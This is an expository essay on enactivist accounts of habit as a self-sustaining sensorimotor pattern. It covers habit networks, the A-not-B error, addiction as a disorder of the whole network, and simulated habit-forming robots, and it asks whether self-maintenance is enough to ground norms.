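Psychologists often use "habit" to mean an automatic response to a cue. In *A genealogical map of the concept of habit*, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2014) chart the influences among 77 thinkers and find that this meaning belongs to only one of two main traditions. That tradition began with philosophers who explained the mind by associations between ideas, and continued with behaviourists, who studied links between stimulus and response. In the other tradition, which includes Félix Ravaisson, John Dewey and Jean Piaget, a habit involves the whole organism and can change with circumstances. The habit view takes its concept from this second tradition, so it counts both playing the piano and biting one's nails as habits.

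Barandiaran defines a habit as a self-sustaining pattern of sensorimotor coordination. In a sensorimotor loop, an agent's movements change what it senses, and what it senses guides its next movements. A pattern of coordination becomes a habit when it and the mechanisms that produce it come to depend on each other for their stability.

When the cellist plays, each movement of the bow changes what she hears and feels, which guides her next movement. Playing also changes her nervous system and muscles in ways that make the same coordination easier to produce. She is then more likely to play again, which strengthens these mechanisms further. Her surroundings may also be part of the loop, as when she leaves the cello beside her favourite chair. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* (2020) quotes the claim in *Sensorimotor Life* that a habit "calls" for its exercise and that the exercise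 makes it more durable.

The loop has a simple form of operational closure, since the playing and the mechanisms depend on each other. It is also precarious to the extent that the skill decays without practice, which varies a good deal. People can often ride a bicycle after a gap of twenty years, and a skill that lasts so long without use looks more like Jonas's idle machine than like a cell.

A habit has viability conditions too. The surroundings have to stay regular enough for the pattern to recur, the repetitions have to come often enough, and variations have to stay within a range that still reinforces the pattern. Nobody sets these limits, just as nobody sets the temperature limit of Barandiaran and Egbert's imaginary cell.

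Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a single habit to a riverbed. Water cuts the bed deeper, and the deeper bed channels more water. The comparison explains the loop well, but it also shows that the loop, like a candle flame, lacks adaptivity. The river does not alter its flow in a way that protects the bed. A drought can end the river, yet few people would say the drought was bad for the river by the river's own standard.

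### From a single habit to a network

It is also unclear whose norm it would be. If nail-biting sets a standard, then whatever leads to more nail-biting is good by that standard, which has little to do with what is good for the person. On Barandiaran's account, an isolated habit would take over the mechanisms that generate an agent's behaviour and use them to perpetuate itself. Barandiaran and Rama therefore say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject.

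The proposed subject is a network of habits. Picking up the car keys is part of both driving to work and going out for milk, so each errand maintains a habit the other needs. Habits can also compete for time or for the same hand, prompt one another in sequence, or combine into a larger skill. Dewey thought that such links keep habits flexible, because a habit that has to work alongside others must adjust as they change, while an isolated habit becomes rigid.

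*Sensorimotor Life* gives the fullest statement of this idea. Its basic unit is the sensorimotor scheme, an organised set of coordinations for doing something, such as making tea. Because schemes depend on one another, using any of them can have what Di Paolo and colleagues call "positive or negative consequences for the viability of the whole". If a cellist damages her hearing and can no longer tune her instrument, this also disrupts her practising, her rehearsing and perhaps her friendships in the orchestra, which all relied on that ability. The dependencies among her schemes determine how much disruption the network can take.

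The book applies the three conditions for agency from 2009 to this network. The network is an individual because its schemes would decay or lose their place without one another. The book's chapter *Sensorimotor agency* proposes that an agent's acts are the processes that make it an individual. The agent is the source of its interactions when it changes its movements or its surroundings to keep the network going. It has a norm because the network can be more or less coherent. Piaget, for instance, described children who were confused that some letters look the same in a mirror and others do not. Two of their ways of recognising things had come into conflict.

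Di Paolo and colleagues also use Piaget's concept of equilibration to explain how such conflicts end. A person first tries to assimilate a new situation by using a scheme she already has. If this fails, she accommodates by changing the scheme. A cellist who picks up a smaller instrument begins with her usual finger spacing, hears that the notes are wrong and brings her fingers closer together. Sometimes a person has to give up one habit so that the others can continue. This capacity to adjust is the counterpart of adaptivity in a bacterium, and the river lacks it.

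*Sensorimotor Life* does not replace the organism with the habit network. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* (2022) summarises the book's position as the view that a human being consists of many autonomous processes in biological, behavioural and social domains that are deeply interwoven but cannot be reduced to one another. A person would then have several sources of norms, and these could conflict.

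### Mental death

If a habit network can be viable, it can also stop being viable. Barandiaran calls this "mental death". It happens when continued disruption permanently destroys a system's capacity to behave coherently, though the body might still be breathing. On a diagram of the network, some patterns would disappear and the links between others would weaken until the agent could no longer pass from one to the next.

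Barandiaran derives a norm from this limit, in the form of one of Kant's imperatives: "behave so as to sustain your capacity to behave". The rule describes what an agent does when it reorganises its habits in response to a threat to all of them.

| | Living cell | Habit network |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Molecules and reactions | Schemes for sensing and moving |
| How the parts support one another | Reactions make the materials that other reactions need | Schemes prompt, complete and exercise one another |
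| What happens to an unsupported part | A membrane breaks down | A skill fades or loses its use |
| Example of regulation | A bacterium changes direction as sugar runs low | A person in distorting goggles relearns how to reach |
| Loss of the organisation | Death | "Mental death" |

The parallel is imperfect because a cell makes its own components, while practice only reshapes nerves and muscles that metabolism built and maintains. A defender of the metabolic view will therefore say that the habit network is precarious only because the body is. A defender of habit-based norms can reply that the thing at risk is a pattern of dependence among activities, which metabolism does not determine even though it maintains the tissue.

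Backgammon is a harder case for the habit view. A bad move brings the player no closer to biological or mental death. If the only norm is to sustain the capacity to behave, then the habit view, like the metabolic view, can't explain why the move is bad. It needs something to connect that very general norm to the particular move.

### Goals and error

Barandiaran and Rama try to fill this gap with a theory of goals. Scientists in several fields have modelled a goal as an attractor, a state that a system moves towards from a range of starting points, as a marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom. Barandiaran and Rama object that a system could then never fail to reach its goal, because whatever state it ended up in would count as the goal, and the ultimate goal of every organism would be to die.

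They instead think of a goal as a constraint that shapes behaviour for a while and then dissolves. They illustrate this with a ball rolling on an elastic blanket. The slopes guide the ball, but the ball's weight also changes the slopes, and someone can change them further by pulling at the edges. The agent corresponds to the activity that shapes the blanket, and the ball corresponds only to the agent's path. When a woman wants a snack, the tension between where she is and what she wants organises her steps to the fridge. Once she has the snack, the blanket changes shape. Even an unattainable goal can guide behaviour, as when a musician trains for years in the hope of playing at a concert hall that no longer exists.

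Goals also nest inside one another. In Barandiaran and Rama's main example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in one particular highball glass. She finds no ginger ale in the fridge or the pantry, and the nearby shop does not have her brand, but a café does. The glass is not in the kitchen cabinet, but she finds it by the sink. After each failure, she tries another means of reaching the same goal. If she had run out of means, she would also have failed to reach the goals that the drink served, such as feeling at ease among her friends. At the top of this arrangement is the maintenance of her whole sensorimotor organisation.

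The account can now explain that a backgammon move is bad because it fails as a means of winning, which serves a larger goal of the player's, and that goal belongs to the way of life that her habits make up. The move can be bad even if that way of life is in no danger. This is an improvement, but it depends on the connections between the levels. Barandiaran and Rama describe these connections in terms of means and ends, but they do not show how much a small failure must matter to the way of life to count as a failure.

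They also set conditions for behaviour to be goal-directed. It has to start under the goal's influence. Someone who finds a 50-euro note in the street was not walking in order to find it, though she does bend down in order to pick it up. While acting, the agent has to be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method if something blocks the way. The agent also has to respond to the outcome, unlike a faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle for ever. After succeeding, the agent moves on to something else, and after failing, it adjusts its attempt, tries another means or gives up and turns to a different goal that makes sense given the failure.

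Error is then a kind of failure of coordination. When a person opens a fridge, reaching forward presupposes that her legs are supporting her weight, and opening her hand presupposes that her arm will reach the handle. If either presupposition is false, the movements no longer fit together, or no longer fit the goal.

An engineer could build a machine that retries, changes methods and moves on, so these conditions alone cannot distinguish intrinsic norms from derived ones. Barandiaran and Rama add that the goals must belong to a precarious network of schemes that makes up the agent's identity. The conditions on behaviour therefore determine whether there is a goal, while the precariousness requirement settles whose goal it is.

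### The infant who searches in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on an error that Piaget made famous. An adult shows a toy to an infant between eight and twelve months old and hides it in place A, where the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy in place B while the infant watches, but a few seconds later the infant reaches for A.

The error becomes more common with more rounds at A. It also requires a delay between the hiding and the search of about three seconds at eight months and five seconds at ten months. If the delay is too long, the error disappears. By around twelve months, infants no longer make it in the classic task. Cats, dogs, horses, donkeys and mules have made similar errors.

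Barandiaran and Rama side with the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who hold that the same processes produce both correct and mistaken reaches, rather than with Piaget, who thought the infant had an immature conception of the hidden object. Motor memory from the earlier rounds favours A, while short-term memory of the latest hiding favours B. Several results fit this explanation. Infants do much better if they sit for the earlier rounds and stand when the toy is at B. Standing up could easily disrupt a habit of reaching, but it is hard to see why it would improve an infant's conception of objects. Infants also make no robust error when they only have to look. And if an experimenter moves them to the opposite side of the table, so that B is on the side where A used to be, they succeed by reaching in the same direction as before.

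A reach to A is not an error by the reaching habit's own standard, because it repeats the habit. Barandiaran and Rama say that a raw habit's goal is its own repetition, and that here this conflicts with the goal of getting the toy. The reach is an error only by the standard of getting the toy, so they have to show that this is the infant's goal and not just the experimenter's.

Some of Barandiaran and Rama's evidence for this is good. If someone moves the container while an infant is on its way, the infant changes course. Infants look at the people around them more often just after a failed search, which suggests that they expected to find something. They may repeat the error for several rounds before correcting it. The evidence that infants can get round obstacles is indirect, as it comes from studies of infants faced with slopes, cliffs and stairs. The clearest sign that an infant still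 wanted the toy would be if it found A empty and went straight to B. Barandiaran and Rama found little published research on this, though experimental psychologists told them that it sometimes happens.

The case is a convincing example of a habit conflicting with a goal, but it does not connect the goal to the maintenance of the network. Missing a toy does not endanger an infant's capacity to behave. Barandiaran and Rama cite work by Melissa Clearfield and colleagues suggesting that errors of this kind help infants develop flexible behaviour. If so, a reach that fails to get the toy benefits the network in the long run. Barandiaran and Rama also leave aside how biological norms carry over into behaviour, so a defender of the metabolic view could still hold that infants care about toys because a growing body needs practice at reaching.

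### Habits that thrive at a person's expense

Smoking is a problem for any theory on which self-maintenance makes something good. Each cigarette strengthens the habit, so it counts as a success by the habit's own standard. Defenders of the metabolic view can at least point out that smoking damages the body. If defenders of the habit view have to rely on the same explanation, they have no separate account of what makes a habit bad.

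Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese answer that the problem comes from considering habits one at a time. They define a bad habit as one that sustains itself but harms the person's well-being, because it consistently overrules other habits and actions that are relevant to the situation. They understand well-being partly as the relative coherence of the person's whole set of habits. By this definition, playing online video games becomes a bad habit when the player regularly neglects friends, homework and housework for it.

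Their main example is Alice, a professional cellist who climbs mountains in her spare time. Each activity involves its own group of habits, which they call a regional identity. A hard climb may injure her hand and keep her from rehearsing, so climbing can be bad for her cello playing. That does not make climbing a bad habit, as long as she can usually balance the two. A bad habit does not have to be mechanical. Someone who tries to smoke unnoticed on a long flight may be very inventive.

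In addiction, one regional identity comes to dominate the rest. A nightclub that once offered dancing and new acquaintances becomes a place to buy drugs. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese use this to explain why some patients who intend to stop still smuggle drugs into a treatment programme. On their account, the treatment threatens the form of life the addiction has built up. *The Clinical Concept of Opioid Addiction Since 1877* (2018) also proposes that an enactive approach may better capture what clinicians see while remaining consistent with the biology.

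If addiction is a disorder of the whole network, treatment should aim to reorganise the network. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese suggest that psychedelic drugs, combined with psychological support, may do this by loosening established patterns of brain activity. They cite a study of psilocybin with cognitive behavioural therapy in which tests confirmed that 67 per cent of participants were not smoking after twelve months. They acknowledge that how these treatments work remains poorly understood. The figure therefore cannot show that participants stopped smoking because their network of habits changed.

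The definition depends heavily on the word "relevant". Homework and housework are relevant partly because teachers and parents expect them. If other people's expectations determine what a habit may not displace, the norm that makes the habit bad is derived. If the person's own network determines it, a thorough addiction may change the standard along with the behaviour. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese point to the frustration that addicted people feel when they cannot develop their other identities. This is a good answer for someone who is still torn, but it does not cover a person who no longer cares about anything else, whose habits might be quite coherent.

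Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese also say that addiction leaves a person with fewer possibilities for action. Barandiaran's rule partly supports this, since someone whose life consists of a single activity has little to fall back on if it becomes impossible. But the same is true of a concert pianist who has given up everything else for the piano, and few people would call her practising a bad habit. Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese acknowledge a grey area. A person may drink wine for years with friends in a tasting club, and the habit may sustain much of her social life until it makes her ill.

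*Personal Autonomy and (Digital) Technology* (2023) bases personal autonomy on networks of habits and uses that account to judge whether a technology enhances or undermines autonomy. Suppose a company builds an app that gets people to check their phones every few minutes. The company's aim explains how the habit started, but on an organisational account the habit's norm depends on what sustains it now. If the checking has become self-sustaining, its viability conditions no longer depend on what the company wanted, though the habit may still persist at the expense of the rest of the user's life.

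Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese mention a player who died of exhaustion after two days of continuous online gaming. It is difficult to describe what he was doing by metabolic standards alone, since he was succeeding at the game while his body failed. His death ended the gaming, but this proves only that the habit needed a living body to continue. A defender of the metabolic view will take it as proof that the body's norm is the basic one, but a cellist also needs oxygen to play, and that need does not determine whether she is playing in tune.

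## What the robot models of habit show

Nobody can remove a person's metabolism to test whether their habits would keep their norms without it. A simulated robot has no metabolism, so if a pattern of behaviour sustains itself in one, something other than metabolism must be sustaining it. Di Paolo, Barandiaran and a few colleagues have been building such robots since the early 2000s.

The approach goes back to Di Paolo's 2003 proposal for "organismically inspired" robotics. Roboticists had often copied individual mechanisms from animals, such as a cricket's way of telling which ear is nearer to a sound, to solve problems that people had chosen. Di Paolo wanted them to copy the organisation of living things instead. The robot would not have to be alive, but he suggested giving it "the mechanisms for acquiring a way of life", by which he meant habits. Egbert and Barandiaran quote this remark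 in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (2014) and present a robot controller that forms habits in this sense.

### A controller made of nodes

Egbert and Barandiaran describe the robot at each moment by its sensorimotor state, which consists of the current readings of its sensors and settings of its motors, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For a robot with one sensor and one motor, the state is a point in a square, and behaviour is a path across the square. The controller makes the robot more likely to follow paths it has followed before. Egbert and Barandiaran compare this to a trail across a meadow, where walkers wear down the grass and the bare ground attracts more walkers. Their model uses neither the fixed list of stimuli and responses that most earlier models of habit start from nor the separate reward signal that some of them add.

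The controller stores the robot's past paths as a set of nodes. It adds a node whenever the nodes near the current state are too few or too weak. Each node records the robot's state at that moment as a position *p*, and how fast each reading and setting was changing as a velocity *v*. It also has a weight *w*, which starts at 0. A node begins to influence the motors ten time units after the controller adds it. Without this delay, the newest nodes would dominate, and the robot would continue whatever it had just been doing instead of repeating older behaviour.

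A node's influence depends on its closeness *c* to the robot's current state and on its strength *g*. If *r* is the distance between the current state and the node's position, then

c = 2 / (1 + e^(1000r²))

g = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0025w))

Closeness is 1 at the node's exact position and drops to 0.1 at a distance of about 0.054, roughly a twentieth of the range of a single sensor. Strength is 1 for a new node. It rises towards 2 as the weight grows and sinks towards 0 as the weight falls. The weight itself changes according to

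dw/dt = −1 + 10c

A node therefore loses one unit of weight per time unit when the robot is far away and gains nine when the robot is exactly at its position. The history of a single node might look like this:

| What the robot does | Weight afterwards | Strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Creates the node | 0 | 1.00 |
| Stays far away for 400 time units | −400 | 0.54 |
| Stays at the node's position for 100 time units | 500 | 1.55 |
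| Stays far away for 1,500 time units | −1,000 | 0.15 |

A robot performing a habit passes each node only briefly, so whether the node keeps its weight depends on how soon the robot returns. Suppose the robot circles a light and spends four time units of each lap at a distance of 0.03 from one node, where *c* is 0.58. The node gains about 23 units of weight per lap and loses one unit per time unit. If a lap takes 20 time units, the node ends each lap about 3 units heavier. If a lap takes 30, it ends about 7 units lighter and gradually fades, even though the robot keeps circling. The limit of about 23 time units per lap is a viability condition of this imaginary habit. Like the food threshold in the model metabolism, it follows from the chosen rates.

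The nodes steer the robot by changing its motor settings *m*:

dm/dt = Σ g·c·(v + a) / Σ g·c

The sums run over all the active nodes. Only the motor components of *v* and *a* count, because the controller cannot set the sensors directly. The velocity *v* makes the robot repeat its earlier movement, while *a* draws it back towards familiar states. If *x* is the current state and *u* is a vector of length 1 in the direction of *v*, then

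a = (p − x) − ((p − x)·u)u

The subtraction removes the part of the pull that lies along the node's direction of movement, so the pull only corrects the robot's path sideways. The 2014 paper misprinted this formula. Egbert and Barandiaran (2015) corrected it in *Corrigendum* and confirmed that their simulations had used the correct version.

Suppose a robot has two motors, no sensors, and a single node at (0.5, 0.5) with velocity (0, 0.1). If the motor settings are (0.47, 0.48), the node is 0.03 away along the first motor's axis and 0.02 away along the second's. The 0.02 is ignored because it is parallel to the node's velocity. Adding the remaining (0.03, 0) to that velocity gives the rate at which the motor settings change, (0.03, 0.1).

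The division in the steering equation produces a weighted average, so the strength of a faded node with no neighbours cancels out, and the node steers the motors as firmly as a new one. This affects how precarious a habit is. In this version of the model, an old habit loses control because newer nodes outweigh it, not simply because time has passed.

### Trained and spontaneous habits

Egbert and Barandiaran first tested the controller on a robot that moves along a line with a light at the centre. For 20 time units, they drove the motor themselves, moving the robot back and forth on one side of the light. When the controller took over, the robot kept moving at about the same distance from the light and with about the same rhythm. At time 35, they put the robot back at its starting point, and it soon resumed the trained movement.

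The controller cannot learn every pattern. Egbert and Barandiaran give the example of a robot that makes swings of one size for ten seconds and of another size for the next ten. No set of nodes can record the switch, because it depends on elapsed time rather than on anything the robot senses or does.

The next robot had two wheels and two directional light sensors, which gave it a four-dimensional sensorimotor space. It moved in a square arena where a robot that left one side reappeared on the opposite side. Egbert and Barandiaran trained copies of it for 100 time units to drive straight to the light, to approach it with a wiggle, or to turn away from it. They moved each robot to a random place every 50 time units, both during and after training. The robots kept the behaviour they had learned, including the wiggle, for longer than the nodes from training could have stayed effective without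 reinforcement. The behaviour must therefore have been renewing the nodes that produced it.

In the last experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran filled the robot's controller with 5,000 nodes along 100 random walks through sensorimotor space, instead of training it. They then started the robot from random positions, let it run for 100 time units each time, and sorted its final movements by eye into five groups. In one group, the robot drove round the light in a square with rounded corners. All five patterns kept this robot within a certain range of distances from the light. Other robots, with different random nodes, had habits that kept them away from the light, or a mixture of both kinds.

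A single run of 100 time units is too short to show that a habit maintains itself, because a node takes about 440 time units without reinforcement to lose half its strength. The recurrence of the same patterns over many runs is better evidence. Sorting the patterns by eye leaves some doubt about whether there were exactly five, but not about whether the robot repeated itself.

Habits also replaced one another. In one case, a robot turned in tight loops, each slightly closer to the light than the last, until it reached states where other nodes controlled its movement. A habit can also prevent another from forming. If a robot always turns away before it gets near the light, it never enters the states in which a habit of circling close to the light could form.

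For Egbert and Barandiaran, a habit includes the robot's behavior as well as the nodes that record it. The nodes steer the robot, its movements change what it senses, and the resulting states renew the nodes. They compare habits to the convection currents in a heated fluid, but no energy has to flow through a node to keep it in existence. They acknowledge that the model has no thermodynamics and that its habits are "dissipative" only in a mathematical sense.

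*[Re] Modeling habits as self-sustained patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Gillard, Fix and Dutech, 2022) reports a replication of the model, with code, in *ReScience C*, a journal for repeating computational research. The replication matters because the argument rests on what a particular set of equations does when it runs. It cannot settle whether the resulting patterns have norms, because that depends on how they are interpreted.

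### How the senses limit a robot's habits

If self-sustaining patterns took the same form in every robot, they would reflect the controller more than the robot's way of life. In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2022) examined whether the patterns differ by giving the same controller to robots with different senses. "Visual" robots had two directional sensors that responded most when they were close to a source and facing it. "Auditory" robots had two sensors that responded to how fast the source was approaching or receding, much as a siren's pitch depends on its movement. The source moved in a circle around the arena and slowed to a stop once per lap.

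Egbert and Barandiaran also changed how habits end. In the new version, a node whose weight falls to zero stops influencing the motors. In states where the robot has few active nodes or none, its motors change at random until it happens on a movement that repeats. If the robot goes long enough without performing a habit, the habit therefore disappears completely, even if no other habit replaces it. This disappearance is closer to precariousness as enactivists define it than the fading in the 2014 model.

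The researchers ran ten robots of each kind and chose one of each for close study because these two had a wide variety of habits and returned to some of them after a break. Other robots soon settled into one pattern. The two chosen robots therefore show what the controller can do but don't represent its usual behavior.

The visual robot performed one habit, D, from about time 750 to time 1,200, driving in loops with squarish corners and avoiding the source. It returned to D briefly three times in the last 500 time units. Another habit, B, appeared at about time 250 and then not again until about 1,250. Its nodes had just enough weight left to survive the gap, and a few repetitions then sustained them until near the end of the simulation. A habit can survive an interruption, but the maximum length depends on how strong its nodes were when the robot stopped performing it.

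One auditory robot and one visual robot each developed a habit of circling the source at a similar distance. Someone watching from above would probably say both were doing the same thing, but their sensor readings and motor settings formed very different patterns. For instance, a visual robot can't get full-strength readings from both sensors at once, because they point in different directions and the arena has only one source.

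The motors provide a better test, because both kinds of robot had the same ones. Egbert and Barandiaran compared the motor settings of 50 visual and 50 auditory robots and found that they were more alike within each group than between the groups (p = 0.011). Random motor activity would have produced the same distribution in both groups, so the senses must have influenced which movements could repeat and become habits.

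This result helps the habit view answer critics who object that the programmer wrote the rule that strengthens repeated behaviour. That rule was the same for every robot and does not determine which behaviours survive. The survivors depend on the robot's body, its surroundings and its history, including its other habits. But the result only shows which habits can survive, not that survival is good for them.

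### Replaying another robot's sensations

Egbert and Barandiaran claim that a habit extends beyond the controller. One way to test this is to give a second controller the same input. If the important part of the habit is inside the controller, the second should do the same thing as the first. Aguilera, Bedia and colleagues (2013) ran this kind of test in *The situated HKB model*, using a simpler robot whose controller consists of two oscillators that represent a sensory and a motor region of the brain.

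The Haken–Kelso–Bunz equation, which dates from 1985 and originally described how people coordinate their two hands, governs φ, the phase difference between the oscillators. With the values that Aguilera and colleagues chose, it is

dφ/dt = 1 + I − 5 sin φ − 2 sin 2φ

Here *I* is the input from a single sensor, which responds to changes in the strength of a stimulus, such as light. The phase difference sets the speed of the two wheels. As the robot moves, the stimulus grows stronger or weaker, which changes φ and hence the movement. Aguilera and colleagues adjusted the other values by hand until the robot moved towards the source. It took a fairly direct route at moderate sensor sensitivity, a corkscrew path at lower sensitivity and a slow spiral at much higher sensitivity.

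They then gave a copy of the controller exactly the same input as the moving robot received. The copy's output had no effect on what it sensed. If φ* is the copy's phase difference and *A* is the gap between the two at the start, then near the resting state

φ*(t) = φ(t) + A·e^(−8.87t)

The gap shrinks to a third of its size in about an eighth of a second, so without disturbances the copy soon matches the original, and the recording is enough to reproduce what happens inside the robot.

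When Aguilera and colleagues added small, independent random disturbances to the original and the copy, the two no longer matched. The variance of the gap between them rose to about six times that of the noise. The gap also drifted slowly, so averaging could not easily remove it. The moving robot's wheels carry the effect of a disturbance back to its sensor, but a disturbance to the copy does not change the copy's input.

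Aguilera and colleagues also plotted how fast φ changes at each value of φ, over 10,000 seconds, while resetting the robot to random conditions every 20 milliseconds. The moving robot's plot had a distinctive shape, which they call the dynamic signature of its climbing. The copy's plot showed only a blurred version of the curve that the equation gives without input. The method contributes to this contrast, because a gap near the resting state shrinks by only about 16 per cent in 20 milliseconds, so the copy had almost no time to catch up between resets.

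The experiment supports the limited conclusion that, under realistic disturbance, some internal patterns last only while the system can act on its surroundings. This fits the idea that a habit consists partly of its performance. But the climbing robot has no habits in the relevant sense, because its behaviour does not alter the oscillators or the strength of the link between them. Repeated climbing therefore does not make it more likely to climb again. The standard for how well it climbs also comes from the researchers who tuned it.

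### A robot that alternates between two lights

In *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour* (2008), Di Paolo and Hiroyuki Iizuka argue that autonomy is a property of a system's organisation, and that it is a mistake to treat it as one more function for a robot to perform. They recommend models in which a robot's preferences arise from the way its behaviour and its internal changes constrain each other. Aguilera, Barandiaran and colleagues developed a robot along these lines in *Self-Organized Criticality, Plasticity and Sensorimotor Coupling* (2015).

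Its controller has three oscillators. One receives input from sensors for light A, another from sensors for light B, and the remaining one drives the wheels. The phase θ of each oscillator *i* changes according to

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Iᵢ + Σ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ω is the oscillator's natural frequency, *I* its sensory input and *K* the strength of its connections to the others. Each oscillator has a preferred phase relation to the rest. While it stays near that relation, its connections do not change. When it strays too far, they change until it finds an acceptable relation again. The robot can therefore rewire itself, and its movements help determine when it does, because they affect its input.

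Aguilera and colleagues tuned this robot with a program. It generated 20 variants, scored them, kept the best four and bred replacements from the higher scorers, over many generations. A variant scored well if it reached a light, stayed near it and kept its oscillators close to their preferred relations. In some trials, the second light was a blinking decoy that the robot had to ignore. No trial required a choice between two steady lights.

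The researchers then gave the best robot that choice 60 times. It went to the same light for several trials in a row, then switched to the other. In a longer test of 1,000 trials, its choices were correlated with those up to about 20 trials away. If the researchers froze the connections while the robot was favouring a light, it went to that light in every later trial. If they froze them during a switch, its choices depended only on where the lights were.

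The internal activity showed a similar structure. The pattern from trials 3 to 8 returned in trials 50 to 58, and the robot was going to light A both times. The pattern changed when the robot's preference changed at trials 10 and 38, but at other times it changed while the preference stayed the same. When the researchers fed the sensors random noise instead, these distinct patterns did not appear. Aguilera, Bedia and Barandiaran repeated the comparison in *Extended Neural Metastability in an Embodied Model of Sensorimotor Coupling* (2016), using a twin that received the same signal as the active robot but could not affect its surroundings. The active robot had additional temporary states that its twin lacked.

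Barandiaran has drawn this activity as a network in which each point is a pattern and each line is a transition between patterns. Some patterns go with a preference for A, some with a preference for B, and some with neither. Three oscillators are enough to produce dozens of patterns. The twin's network has different patterns with different connections. Barandiaran uses the active robot's network to illustrate mental death as the loss of too many points and lines.

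The illustration describes more than the experiment shows. Unlike the node-based robots, this model has no decay in the equation for its connections, so disuse alone does not weaken a pattern. Patterns appear and disappear as the connections change, but the oscillators would keep running even if every preference were lost.

It is also unclear what would count as a mistake for the two-light robot. Its preference for A over B is in one sense its own, since nobody selected it for preferring either. But if it goes to B during a run of visits to A, nothing in the model makes this a failure. The only standards in the set-up are the researchers' scores for reaching lights and for keeping the oscillators near their preferred relations. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* raises this as a general problem for robots that researchers breed according to scores,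 because the limits on their behaviour come from outside.

### Whether anything matters to the robot

Egbert and Barandiaran think their habit-forming robots escape this difficulty. In their 2022 study, they distinguish solving a problem from having one. A self-driving car that takes a hungry passenger to a restaurant solves the passenger's problem but has none of its own, whereas a bacterium swimming towards food is solving its own problem. Egbert and Barandiaran didn't design the robots to perform a task, and they never scored the robots' behaviour as success or failure. Even so, they argue, each habit has a basic problem, since it will disappear unless the robot performs it again.

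If this is a problem, it is a problem for the habit rather than the robot. Only the mapping from sensing to moving is at risk. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that the simulated body is not, and that the wheels and sensors of a physical version would not be either. When habit D gives way to another habit, the robot still has a way of behaving. Even if it lost every habit, its motors would start to change at random and it would form new habits as it did at the beginning. Nothing in the model corresponds to permanently losing the ability to behave. Egbert and Barandiaran plan to study how to keep a whole network of habits alive, and in 2014 they left open whether a single habit is enough for autonomy.

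The habits also lack a clear counterpart to hunger, since the controller has no rule that sends the robot back to a node because the node is close to vanishing. In the 2014 equations, a node's share of the steering instead shrinks as the node weakens relative to its neighbours. A particular habit may still happen to lead the robot back to a node before it vanishes, and the pull towards familiar states helps the habit survive small disturbances. These effects make a habit robust, but they don't make it adaptive. Egbert and Barandiaran wrote in 2014 that they had not yet explored the adaptivity of habits in detail.

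A later controller comes closer to this. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* describes a robot with a network of habit-forming units that take turns controlling it. The controller strengthens or weakens a way of moving depending on whether it supports the rest of the network, so a movement can be bad for something larger than itself, as the habit view requires. The robot learned to tell objects apart without a separate score for correct answers. However, the experimenters supplied the network's structure in advance, so the robot was maintaining an organisation it had not produced.

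Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) suggest another extension: giving the robot an internal variable such as blood sugar and studying how healthy and unhealthy habits form around it. "Unhealthy" would then have a definite meaning in the model, because a habit could thrive while the robot's blood sugar fell to a dangerous level. But the standard that made the habit unhealthy would come from a simulated body, and the habit's own standard would still be its repetition.

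## Whether keeping oneself going is enough to create a norm

Anyone who doubts that things matter to a simulated robot can raise the same doubt about a cell. A cell's chemistry is far more intricate than a robot's controller, but it too consists of processes that bring about more of the same processes. Defenders of the metabolic view and of the habit view both think that self-maintenance, if it is of the right sort, is enough for things to go well or badly. Their shared reasoning has four steps:

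1. Something lasts only as long as its own activity sustains it.
2. It therefore continues under some conditions and stops under others.
3. An event can make it more likely or less likely to continue.
4. Events that help it to continue are good for it, and events that hinder it are bad for it.

A scientist could check the first three steps with instruments. The word "good" appears only in step 4. In 2005, Di Paolo went from the first step to the last in one sentence, writing that self-production "becomes a unity and a norm". Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2015) quote and dispute this remark in *Enactivism, action and normativity*.

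### Flame, hurricane, riverbed and cell

The heat of a candle flame melts wax, which climbs the wick, turns to vapour and burns. The hot gas rises and draws in fresh air from below, so the flame helps to supply itself with both fuel and oxygen. It is also selective about gases, though nobody concludes that it is looking for oxygen. Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward point out in *Living systems* that oxygen or nitrogen dioxide will keep it alight, while argon and carbon dioxide will not.

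A hurricane draws moist air off a warm sea. The vapour in it condenses as the air rises, and the heat this releases makes the air rise faster, which pulls in more moist air. The storm loses its supply of moist air over land and dissipates. A riverbed channels the water that deepens it, but the dry bed can remain for years after the water stops.

| | Flame | Hurricane | Riverbed | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
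| Helps to bring in what sustains it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Soon disappears if the supply stops | Yes | Yes | No | Usually |
| Has several parts that rebuild one another | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Adjusts its activity as it nears its limits | No | No | No | Yes |

Requiring dependence on a constant supply rules out only the riverbed, while requiring a membrane would also rule out the flame and the hurricane. According to Virgo (2016), in *Towards an enactive origin of life*, Maturana and Varela changed their definition of autopoiesis to exclude examples such as typhoons. Virgo thinks this was a mistake. Molecules constantly cross a cell's membrane, and the membrane can break and re-form, so it is often unclear which molecules are inside the cell. It is also hard to see why having a membrane should make anything good or bad.

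Gambarotto and Mossio (2022) offer a more promising candidate in *Enactivism and the Hegelian Stance on Intrinsic Purposiveness*. They use "constraint" to mean a structure that channels a flow of energy or matter. A cell's constraints depend on one another for their upkeep, and the cell would not exist without them, so it helps determine its own conditions of existence. The water cycle is also a loop, but outside conditions are enough to produce it. The same reasoning excludes the riverbed, since rain on sloping ground will cut some channel.

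The hurricane is harder to exclude, because outside conditions alone don't determine whether there is one. Most stretches of warm sea have no hurricane over them at any given moment, since a storm has to get started before its own circulation can sustain it. Gambarotto and Mossio could answer that a hurricane doesn't have several constraints that maintain one another, but whether it does depends on how one divides a storm into parts.

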